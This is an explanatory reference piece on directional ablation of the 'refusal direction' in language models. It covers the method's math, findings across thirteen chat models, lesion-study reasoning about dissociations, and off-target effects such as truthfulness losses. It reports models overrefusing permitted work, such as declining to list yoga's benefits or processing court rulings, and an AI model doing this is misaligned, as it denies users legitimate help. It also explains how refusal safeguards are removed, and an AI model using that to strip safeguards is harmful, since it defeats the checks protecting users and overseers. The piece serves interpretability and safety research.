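# What directional ablation of refusal can and cannot show about model reasoning

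## What is directional ablation, and when is it said to reveal a hidden ability?

Directional ablation changes the internal state of a neural network, which at any point in processing is a long list of numbers. Researchers choose one direction in the space of such lists and delete the part of the current list that lies along it. They use the technique mainly on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known target is a direction associated with refusing requests. Deleting that direction makes a chat model refuse far fewer requests.

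When a model fails at a task but succeeds after the direction is deleted, some researchers also conclude that it could do the task all along and that refusal had prevented it. Neurologists reason similarly when they infer what a part of the brain does from how a patient changes after that part is damaged or removed (a lesion). Ablation alone does not establish the researchers' conclusion, though it may well be right in particular cases. Understanding why requires knowing exactly what the ablation removes.

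### Activations and directions

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every stage of processing it holds a list of numbers for each token. These numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the processing runs through a stack of layers that all work on one running list, or vector, per token. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step that one layer takes roughly as

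new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

where the attention part brings in information from other tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information held at one token. Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the earlier layers have contributed. Barez and colleagues describe it as a shared communication channel. For ablation the sharing matters a great deal: whatever a researcher deletes from the stream is gone for every later layer that would have read it, including layers that have nothing to do with refusing.

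A vector of a few thousand numbers is a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions, so we can speak of directions in that space. The idea that a direction can represent a concept predates today's models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 finding that, in one family of word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction separated male words from female ones.

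Researchers disagree about how far this generalises. Language models represent the days of the week as something like a circle, so the strong version of the hypothesis, that a network represents every concept it uses as a direction, is false. The weak version, that networks represent some concepts as directions, has plenty of support, but success with one concept in one model doesn't guarantee success with another. Word vectors that solved 75% of the analogies in one test solved fewer than 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues also retell a case from a small model of the board game Othello. Researchers got only 62 to 75% accuracy when they looked for a direction separating black stones from white ones, but 99% when they looked for one separating "my stone" from "your stone". The information was there in a simple form, but not under the description the researchers first used, and "refusal"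 is also a description that researchers bring to a model.

### The refusal direction and its removal

Let μ be a model's average activation on requests it refuses, and ν its average activation on requests it answers. The refusal direction is the difference μ − ν. Dividing it by its length gives r, a vector of length one in the same direction.

Directional ablation then replaces an activation x by

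x′ = x − (x·r)r

The term x·r is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and it measures how far x extends along r. If x = (3, 4, 0) and r = (1, 0, 0), the dot product is 3, so the formula subtracts 3 × (1, 0, 0) = (3, 0, 0), leaving (0, 4, 0). The part of x at right angles to r doesn't change. Repeating the operation has no further effect, because the new vector no longer extends along r.

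In this example r happens to line up with one of the coordinates, which makes the operation look cleaner than it can be in other cases. Suppose a toy model's average activation is (4, 5, 2) on refused requests and (1, 1, 2) on answered ones, where the first number tracks refusing and the second tracks how dangerous the request sounds. The difference is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, and so r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing r from x = (3, 4, 0) leaves (0, 0, 0). This erases the information about danger along with the tendency to refuse, because refused requests also tend to sound dangerous and a difference of averages picks up everything on which the two groups differ.

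In the toy model, refused requests average 6.4 along r and answered requests average 1.4. Ablation sets the value to 0, which is typical of neither group. It may therefore put a model in a state that it never enters without intervention, so we shouldn't assume that an ablated model is in its ordinary answering state.

Studies differ in how they form the two groups. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compares harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sorts requests by whether the model refused. For ordinary chat models, both methods produce nearly the same groups, because these models refuse almost everything in the standard collections of harmful requests. Because of this overlap, you can't tell from the definition alone whether such a direction has to do with refusing, with harm,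 or with both.

Researchers can do the subtraction while the model runs, or they can change the model's weights (its stored parameters) so that no component writes along r. Arditi and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent. Either method produces a refusal-ablated model.

### What happened in thirteen chat models

Nearly all later writing on directional ablation of refusal starts from the work of Arditi and colleagues. They first tried to trace refusal component by component, but found only the rough outline of a circuit. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the blog post that preceded their paper, they then proposed that many different harmful requests might all pass through one intermediate feature that leads the model to refuse. If so, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should make the model refuse requests it has no reason to refuse.

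They tested both predictions on 13 openly available chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To test erasure, they gave each model 100 harmful requests, then searched the replies for stock refusal phrases and used a separate model to classify them as safe or unsafe. The intact models refused nearly all the requests. With the direction removed, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe replies. To test injection, they added the direction to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. One model refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

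That last reply casts a little doubt on the name "refusal direction", since amplifying a model's representation of danger would presumably produce much the same reply. The paper acknowledges that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or something that has no simple name.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". The erasure experiment tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the model does not refuse without it. The injection experiment tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that adding it is enough to produce refusal. Both words are somewhat stronger than the data support.

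On whether the direction is necessary for refusal, the experiments show that deleting it makes refusals much rarer on average over the requests and conditions tried, though the size of the drop varies with those conditions. When the same group tested a refusal-ablated Llama-2 model on a set of harmful requests under twelve different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the model complied in 30% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points. A Qwen model of the same size complied in 77%, with a standard deviation of only 6 points. So something besides the deleted direction could still produce refusals in the Llama model.

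Later work also distinguished between kinds of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven groups of requests that models decline. Some of these requests are unsafe, while others are too vague to answer, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat it as a person with a body. The directions were related but clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups.

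The claim that adding a direction is sufficient to cause refusal is better supported, but it proves less. Joad and colleagues found that adding any one of their eleven directions raised refusals in almost the same way, on both harmful and harmless requests. Since all eleven have this effect, it is weak evidence that any one of them is the model's own mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example of this gap in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that an intervention on activations can show that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the direction is *the* refusal mechanism or a variable the model itself computes with. The direction can still be used to control behaviour, but with limits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* that the average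 difference between answering and refusing states does not reliably switch refusal both on and off.

None of this undoes the original result, which is striking and which other groups have built on many times. For the question of hidden abilities, however, the more important limit is that "necessary" and "sufficient" here both concern *refusing*. Grant both claims in full, for every model and every request. It then follows that a model without the direction will not refuse. Nothing follows about whether it can solve a puzzle, recall a fact or report on its own workings, because nobody varied or measured those things in the two experiments. (The paper does check that scores on general benchmarks mostly hold up after ablation, but that is a check for side effects, and the procedure for choosing the direction had already favoured candidates that changed little on harmless requests.)

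In one of the paper's examples, a refusal-ablated Llama-3 model was asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. It offered to help, then explained that no such evidence exists and listed reasons to think the Earth is round. When ablation removes a refusal, the rest of the model determines what output replaces it.

### An ability and its display

Saying that refusal *hides* an ability assumes that a system can have an ability without showing it. Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished between having an ability, which they call competence, and showing it, which they call performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Here, "display" means performance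 and "ability" means competence. Either can occur without the other. A student may pass an exam by cheating, or know the material but panic and fail.

A language model often does worse when asked which of two sentences is better English than when researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. The question requires an explicit judgement, a demand that has nothing to do with grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares such failures to that of a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs, but only because of how the question was worded. A single result, whether a failure or a success, does not show whether an ability is present.

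The case closest to refusal is what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic interference, in which a network has a working method for a problem but another process interferes with it. Their example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Partway through training, the network already contained a general method for these sums but still did badly on new ones, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its scores improved once training had removed the memorised answers.

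Refusal could interfere in this way. A model trained to decline a class of questions may do most of the computation needed to answer one and then output an apology. In that case it has a latent ability, something it can already compute but does not normally show in its output. Ablation would then be a form of elicitation, the general term for getting a model to show an ability it has, whether by prompting, training or intervention.

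With modular addition, though, researchers had found the general method inside the network while its scores were still poor, so they did not have to infer it from the later success, whereas the success after ablating refusal is often the main evidence that there was a hidden ability. The notion of "ideal conditions" also fits ablation less well. A student who cannot do a sum in their head but can do it with pen and paper is the same student throughout, but ablation changes the computation itself at every layer. Strictly, success after ablation shows only that the altered network has the ability, and we need a further argument to conclude that the intact network has it too.

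### Three readings of one result

Suppose a study reports that a model does X after ablation but did not do X before. There are at least three ways to understand the report.

The result is exciting under the *release* interpretation, in which the intact model already carried out the computation behind X, refusal kept the outcome from reaching the output, and ablation removed that block. People usually mean this when they say that ablation has revealed a hidden ability.

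Ablation may instead increase the model's *willingness* to answer, or to say yes, without making it better at the task. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that declines every question scores zero. If ablation makes it pick an option every time, it will score about 25% by guessing. The problem is worse with yes-or-no questions. A model that always answers "yes" when asked whether a text contains an error will catch every real error, but it will also report errors in texts that have none. Counting only its successes cannot distinguish this from real skill, so one also has to check the cases where the right answer was "no".

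The remaining possibility is that the intervention produced a *new or damaged state*, and that X belongs to this state. An edit can yield a sensible result without using the model's ordinary machinery. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey of a neighbouring technique, discusses interventions that reproduce the expected output through components that are disconnected or dormant in normal operation. Such an intervention causes the output but doesn't show how the unmodified model works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions that studies of model internals tend to make without stating them, including that an edit activates no dormant parallel circuit and that an ablation removes the whole of the concept it targets. The intervention may also damage the model. *Where Do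 Reasoning Models Refuse?* finds that removing the direction suppresses refusal less reliably and harms general performance more in models built to reason at length before they answer than in ordinary chat models.

The readings are compatible, and a single experiment may give some support to each. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether models can notice when someone has tampered with their activations. It finds that detections rise after ablation and concludes that the ability is "underelicited", which is a claim of release. It also distinguishes a model's ability to name what someone inserted from its willingness to report that anything is there, and notes that the ablated model becomes incoherent when the tampering is strong.

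The readings predict different further evidence. If ablation released an ability, the intact model should contain traces of the right answer, and gentler methods such as a better prompt should bring out at least part of that ability. If ablation only made the model more willing to answer, wrong answers and false alarms should increase along with successes. A new or damaged state is harder to identify. One sign would be that deleting an arbitrary direction of matched size, unrelated to refusal, has a similar effect; another would be changes in tasks that refusal never affected. The rest of this reference covers which of these readings the evidence supports, beginning with what brain lesion studies have taught about this kind of inference.

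## What can be inferred when damage impairs one ability and spares another?

Neuropsychologists learn about the healthy mind by testing people with brain injuries. The release interpretation of ablation relies on the same kind of inference, from a damaged system to an intact one. In neuropsychology, this inference depends on an assumption about what damage does.

### The normal system minus a part

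The philosopher Martin Davies discusses this assumption in *Double Dissociation* (2010), quoting the psychologist Max Coltheart's claim that brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". If the mind consists of components, an injury may weaken or delete some of them, while the others work as before, as far as they can without the missing ones. Any theory of the normal mind must therefore be able to reproduce the patient's behaviour when some of the components it proposes are weakened or removed.

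The subtraction assumption allows for compensation, because a patient who has lost the usual way of doing a task may use intact components in a new way without adding any new ones. But compensation makes successes harder to interpret, because the patient may have passed a test by a method that healthy people never use.

Directional ablation subtracts a vector, but this doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model will keep running normally, as the subtraction assumption requires. As in the earlier toy model, ablation can leave later layers with a value that neither refused nor answered requests normally produce, and those layers may then work differently. The assumption therefore needs to be tested for language models.

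### One impaired task, one spared task

A single dissociation occurs when a lesion impairs one task and spares another. For example, after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, the patient known as HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. This suggests but does not establish that long-term and short-term memory are separate systems.

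HM's case alone doesn't support that. According to the dominant theory of the 1960s, new memories reached the long-term store only through the short-term one. Long-term memory therefore needed everything that short-term memory needed, plus some further process, and HM might have lost only that further process.

A single dissociation can also arise when one task is harder than the other. In *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) give the example of people who walk normally but can hardly run. Both activities use the same legs and lungs, but running demands more of them.

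Suppose two tasks draw on the same resource, and a healthy system has 100 units of it. The easy task needs 40 units for a perfect score, and the hard task needs 80. Below those levels, scores fall in proportion to the units available.

| Units left | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 100% | 75% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |

A patient with 40 units of the resource left performs one task perfectly and fails half of the other. This is a textbook single dissociation, although the system has only one resource. Psychologists call such a pattern a resource artefact. The neuroscientist Karl Lashley had reported something similar in rats by 1930. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but rats could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half of the cortex.

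### Teuber's second patient

Damage to the temporal lobes makes people worse at telling things apart by sight. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that even if the same patients could still tell things apart by touch, this wouldn't show that the temporal lobes specialise in vision, because both abilities might depend on them, with the visual one just more easily impaired. Better evidence would come from a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who could still tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Teuber called the two cases together a double dissociation.

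A patient known as KF showed the reverse pattern in memory. After a severe head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. If long-term memory depended on short-term memory, KF could not have learned normally. Tim Shallice, who went on to study KF, at first told a colleague that the case was "theoretically impossible". The case led researchers to favour models in which memories can reach the long-term store without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

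The reverse case is informative because, as the table above shows, no amount of damage to that one resource produces a patient who does better on the hard task than on the easy one. With other tasks, however, damage to a single resource can produce what looks like a double dissociation. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) consider one task on which scores fall in step with capacity and another on which they hold up until about 30% of capacity is lost, then drop steeply. To use invented scores, a patient with 75% of capacity left might score 75 on the first task and 98 on the second, while a patient with 30% left might score 30 and 10. Each patient does better on a different task, but they differ only in how much capacity they have lost.

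We can recognize this case because patient 1 does better than patient 2 on both tasks. Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients on each task, not the tasks within each patient. Patient A should do better than patient B on one task and worse on the other. Differences in a single resource cannot produce this pattern if having more of the resource never lowers either score.

### Breaking machines whose design is known

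Ruling out a single resource does not show that two tasks have separate mechanisms. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two tasks that share almost all their machinery, but each also needs one tiny component that the other doesn't. Damage to either of these components can eliminate one ability and leave the other intact. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns but able to eat peanuts, and another allergic to peanuts but able to eat prawns, but this doesn't show that people have separate systems for digesting the two foods.

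Chater's other examples don't need even the tiny components. A healthy person stands up to write on a blackboard or to pick fruit, and uses the right hand for both. Someone with an injured right hand can't write but can still pick fruit with the left. Someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. This is a double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same limbs, and it arises because each task has a different backup.

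Chater and Ganis had earlier tried the inference on a real design, a simple electronic circuit that stores one bit, of the kind used to build computer memory registers. They treated the circuit as a patient with two abilities, "repetition" (passing on each symbol as it arrives) and "rehearsal" (holding on to one symbol and ignoring whatever follows). They then worked out what the circuit would do after each of a full range of possible faults, such as a cut wire or a gate stuck at one value. Five faults abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and sixteen abolished both.

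This circuit consists of seven logic gates, and no group of them is responsible for either repetition or rehearsal. The best higher-level description is that one half of the circuit admits or blocks the input and the other half stores the output. Because both halves take part in both tasks, the double dissociation counts against this description, even though it is the most accurate one. Someone following the usual reasoning would instead infer a repetition module, a rehearsal module and perhaps a switch to choose between them, and would attribute the sixteen faults to a broken switch.

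Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, made a similar case with a neural network that had learned its task, which is closer to a language model than a logic circuit is. Plaut started from two patients with reading disorders. One read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, and the other read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Plaut's network learned to read both kinds of word with the same connections. A forward pathway made a first approximation of a word's meaning, and a loop then refined it. Removing 20% of the forward connections mostly harmed abstract words, while removing 70% of the loop's connections mostly harmed concrete words, which have more features of meaning for the loop to use.

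Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts what Plaut's network does but doesn't count it against the method. Bullinaria thinks the dispute is largely about the meaning of "module", since the two lesions damage parts of the network that do recognisably different jobs. Bullinaria also warns that very small networks produce spurious double dissociations because single units have too much influence in them. In larger simulations with one uniform hidden layer and word frequency held constant, damage produced only single dissociations, in which items that followed a rule survived more damage than exceptions did.

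A double dissociation may well be a sign of some difference inside the network, but it does not identify that difference. Plaut's network was divided into first guess and refinement, whereas the experimenter's labels were "abstract" and "concrete". "Refusal" and "reasoning" are also experimenters' labels, so they may not match the divisions inside a model.

The crossing pattern can appear even when the two kinds of damage don't affect two separate parts of a network. McClelland and Lupyan (2003), in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a single network to form the past tenses of English verbs. With 80% of its connections missing from the start, it learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of exceptions. When they instead hid the regular ending in 60% of the training examples, to simulate a hearing impairment, it learned 38% of regular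 verbs and 97% of exceptions. These scores cross in the way Shallice required, although the network models childhood disorders, and damage after learning may have different effects.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) reports the largest demonstration of this kind. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from an exact simulation of the chip inside an early Atari console and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others. They say it would be "grossly misleading" to call one of these a Donkey Kong transistor, because the transistors carry out elementary operations, such as adding bits, that one game happens to need at start-up and another doesn't.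 They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been performing a single operation over and over. Answering a benchmark question is much more like running a whole video game than like doing a single addition.

### Reversed association

In 1988 the psychologists Dunn and Kirsner looked for a pattern of results that would strictly rule out a single underlying process. A crossing double dissociation doesn't rule one out, because the same process can help one task and harm another. For example, a more cautious chat model correctly refuses more harmful requests but correctly answers fewer harmless ones. If two models differ only in caution, each will therefore score higher than the other on one of these measures.

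Dunn and Kirsner's answer was the reversed association, which Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, define as a combination of two findings. Between one pair of conditions, the scores on both tasks move in the same direction. Between another pair, they move in opposite directions. Three conditions are enough, as in this invented example:

| Condition | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 |
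| 2 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 75 | 55 |

Suppose a single process p determines both scores, and each score depends on p monotonically, meaning that as p increases the score only rises or only falls. Both scores rise between conditions 1 and 2, so they must change in the same direction as p changes. X rises again between conditions 2 and 3, so Y should rise too, but it drops by 15 points. No single process of this kind fits all three rows. More generally, if X = g₁(p) and Y = g₂(p) and both functions are monotonic, then Y is a monotonic function of X, and a graph of Y against X can't rise and then fall.

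The weak point of this proof is its premise that performance changes monotonically with p. If performance on some task is best at an intermediate level of p, a single process can produce a reversed association. Many tasks might be like this. For instance, an assistant performs badly with either too little caution or too much.

A reversed association also does not show that the underlying processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample to Dunn and Kirsner's own claim that it does. Suppose the score on one task is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, and the first process completely determines the second, with p₂ = −p₁². The score is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on the other task simply rises with p₁, the two tasks show a reversed association even though the processes are not independent. We can use the method to infer that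 there is more than one process, but not to identify the processes.

### Evidence, not proof

Davies argues that these counterexamples to double dissociations refute a rule of inference that working neuropsychologists never relied on. Teuber did write of "conclusive proof", but commentators had pointed out by 1968 that the conclusion doesn't follow logically. Researchers look for the best explanation of all their evidence, and a double dissociation is one piece of it. Davies notes that there are papers called "What do double dissociations prove?" and "Why double dissociations don't mean much", but none called "Reaction times don't mean much", even though reaction times don't prove theories either.

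Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Let T₂ be the theory that two tasks have separate mechanisms, T₁ the theory that they share one, and D the observed dissociation. Then

Pr(T₂ | D) / Pr(T₁ | D) = [Pr(D | T₂) / Pr(D | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how far the evidence should move us. Suppose we initially think a shared mechanism is four times as probable as separate ones, and the dissociation is ten times as likely if the mechanisms are separate than if they are shared. The odds become 10 × ¼, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of separate mechanisms. This calculation already allows for the possibility that a shared mechanism produced the dissociation. If that were impossible, the ratio would be infinite instead of ten.

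Davies estimates how likely one of the counterexamples was to arise by chance. Plunkett and Bandelow trained a single network on English plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. By their strictest definition, 126 copies lost the irregular verbs and kept the regular ones, and one copy did the reverse. A double dissociation did therefore arise by chance, but Davies estimates its probability at about 1.3 in a million, roughly the chance that two copies drawn at random would form such a pair. To judge whether the dissociation favours separate mechanisms, we would also need the corresponding probability for a network with two routes. Davies describes how to get that figure but doesn't have it.

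I̶n practice the two camps are closer than their titles suggest.

Chater accepts that even a single dissociation can be strong evidence when whole classes of theory cannot reproduce it. Davies's reply is convincing and also applies to language models. We should ask how likely an ablation result would be if refusal and reasoning relied on the same mechanisms.

### Refusals vanish, benchmark scores hold

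Studies of refusal ablation typically report that refusals drop sharply while scores on general tests hardly move. Some researchers draw a strong conclusion from such results. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) silenced a small set of MLP activations instead of ablating a direction, and refusals fell by more than half in most of the models tested. Because the replies remained coherent and useful, the paper concluded that it had found "a refusal gate overlaid on an otherwise capable model".

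When damage impairs one ability and spares another, the result is called a single dissociation. It shows that the model can pass tests of the spared ability without the removed component, which rules out wholesale damage to the model. It doesn't show that the intact model makes no use of the component on those tests, because another part of the model may have taken over after the removal.

It also doesn't show that refusing and reasoning are separate. Teuber's worry about sight and touch applies here too, because refusing may be the more fragile of two abilities with a common basis. Suppose that both depend on the model's representation of what a request is about. Choosing among four answers may need only a rough version of that representation, while deciding whether to refuse needs a finer one. Damage to the representation would then eliminate refusals before it lowered the test scores.

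If a test is too insensitive to detect a loss of reasoning, stable scores are equally likely whether or not the ablation harmed reasoning. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the scores are not evidence that reasoning was spared or that it was harmed.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects. Each model was tested intact, without its refusal direction, and without a random direction. Neither ablation moved any score by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the paper concluded that general capability was intact. The random-direction control shows that removing the refusal direction affects scores on this exam about as little as removing an arbitrary one. But because neither ablation lowered the scores much, the comparison doesn't show how much damage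 it would take to lower them. The models also had only four tokens for each answer, which is too few for written reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that scores on harder tests, including competition mathematics, generally fell after ablation.

A test's format can also suppress refusal before any ablation. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), researchers gave a Llama model questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both as open questions and as multiple choice. Removing the refusal direction made the model less likely to refuse the open questions that it had mostly refused before, and left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that the intervention is specific to refusal. However, as the title indicates, having to pick a letter already suppresses refusal, so the unchanged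 probabilities are weak evidence of how ablation affects the answers a model gives when it would otherwise have refused.

Some studies find that the same damage impairs both safety and reasoning. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) silenced neurons it had identified as critical for safety. Misaligned replies rose by 13% and accuracy in mathematics fell by 18%, whereas silencing the same number of random neurons reduced mathematical accuracy by 7%. The paper infers that mathematical reasoning and safety are strongly entangled. That may be right, but a joint loss is also ambiguous. Neurologists have long known that one injury can destroy two unrelated components that happen to lie side by side. Similarly, neurons chosen for their effect on safety may include some that contribute separately to arithmetic.

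### The missing half

Completing the double dissociation would require an ablation that impairs a model's reasoning but leaves its refusals unchanged. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) states the requirement in terms of subspaces, which are sets of directions. Removing one subspace must selectively impair one task, and removing another must selectively impair the other.

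To show that refusal survives the ablation of reasoning, the model must still refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. A model so badly damaged that it apologises in reply to everything has a perfect refusal rate but can no longer tell the two kinds of request apart. The refusal test should include borderline requests, since a model might recognise blatantly harmful ones with very little understanding left. The reasoning-ablated model should also score worse than the refusal-ablated model on reasoning and better on refusal.

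Success would make the release interpretation more plausible, because it would count against the idea that refusal is merely the more fragile of two abilities that share a basis. Showing that the intact model had been computing the answers it withheld would still require evidence from the intact model.

Researchers have produced results of the required form for other pairs of abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a Qwen model answers a question about how heat ageing affects a rubber band. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors when its "language neurons" were ablated, and it wrote grammatical sentences that reached the wrong conclusions when its "physical reasoning neurons" were ablated. One question is only an illustration, but an equivalent result for refusal and reasoning would look much like it.

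Two kinds of damage can each do more harm to a different ability without affecting separate parts of a network. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) describes experiments that disturbed either the angle or the length of a model's activation vectors. Changing the angle did far more harm to the model's general predictions, while changing the length did more harm to its accuracy on subject-verb agreement, lowering it by 20.4% against 1.6% at one matched strength. The paper calls this evidence of "partial functional separation". That may be right, but every vector has both an angle and a length, so these can't be two separable parts of the network in the way that two brain regions are.

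*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports a double dissociation within refusal. The Gemma model it studied initially refused or deflected every harmful request and every question about itself, such as what its system prompt was. Ablating features associated with harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests to 55% and left refusals of questions about itself at 100%. Ablating features associated with self-reference cut refusals of questions about itself to 35%, but refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. Ablating random features changed nothing.

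Khindkar and Povarova suggest that the model may have either two separate refusal circuits or two detectors that feed one shared refusal stage. They favour separate circuits because the two ablations take effect at different depths in the network. But ablating the harmful-content features close to the output also made the model more forthcoming about itself, which fits a shared final stage at least as well. The samples are small (10 to 20 prompts per category), and ablating the self-reference features mostly turned formal refusals into evasions, so the model disclosed little more than before.

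## What changes besides refusals when the refusal direction is removed?

Removing a refusal direction has several off-target effects (unintended changes) in ordinary chat models, and these matter for the release interpretation. If ablation also makes a model wordier, more optimistic or less truthful, a success after ablation may come from one of those changes, even if refusal was not suppressing anything.

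Removing the refusal direction appears to have larger side effects on tasks where a model has to take a position and put it into words than on exams with fixed answers, which mostly show little change.

### Knowledge and arithmetic

Arditi and colleagues compared their models before and after ablation on four standard tests: MMLU, ARC (school science questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems at grade-school level) and TruthfulQA, which asks about things that many people wrongly believe. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

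| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The changes in the first three columns look like noise, with seven gains and eight losses, nearly all under a point. But all five models scored lower on TruthfulQA. Most of these drops are individually small enough to be chance, but if gains and losses were equally likely, all five models would score lower only once in 32 tries.

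For these 2024 figures, the researchers followed a public leaderboard of the time in giving models the questions without the markers that frame a conversation. The chat models therefore took the exams outside the format in which they had learned to refuse. The refusal direction may affect the models less there than in a conversation, and if so, removing it would also do less harm.

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* reports similar MMLU results for six newer models. The largest change, the 2.1 points mentioned in the previous section, was in one Qwen model, whose score fell from 74.7% to 72.6% when its refusal direction was removed. Removing a random direction instead gave 74.8%. In the other five models, neither ablation changed the score by more than 0.7 points. With 1,000 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even the largest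 change may be partly chance.

A model's MMLU score can hold steady even when an edit damages its other behaviour. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, one of the six models, the researchers found no direction whose removal disabled refusal and left replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They removed the best candidate they had, and they conclude that this removed a good deal of harmless behaviour along with refusal. Yet the model's MMLU score went from 71.2% to 71.3%, so the exam was apparently too insensitive to detect the damage, as the previous section warned it might be.

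The effect on arithmetic is less predictable. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found changes on GSM8K ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8 across three models, in single runs. The standard error on that test was about 1.3 points, so the largest loss is too big to be sampling error. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer tend to lose more. Even for ordinary chat models, we can't assume that a new refusal-ablated model does arithmetic as well as the original just because an earlier one did.

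### Truthfulness and tone in a court's documents

The clearest loss of truthfulness comes from a study of language models at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use them on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries of legal documents. Criminal rulings describe violence and sexual offences in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add unrequested warnings. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a test of 5,200 such requests from 100 extracts of public rulings, in German, French, Italian and English. They then removed the refusal direction from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and its refusals on the test fell from 6.8% to zero.

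On general tests, scores fell by 0.7 points on MMLU and by 0.2 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Scores rose by 0.5 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output. TruthfulQA fell by 7.1 points, from 71.5. That is twice the largest drop in the 2024 table, and again the other scores barely moved.

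Arditi and colleagues suggested that their smaller drops on TruthfulQA occurred because its categories, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. They also cited earlier researchers who trained the safety behaviour out of a model, without ablation, and saw its TruthfulQA score fall. This suggests that at least part of the drop comes from the loss of refusal, whatever method is used to remove it.

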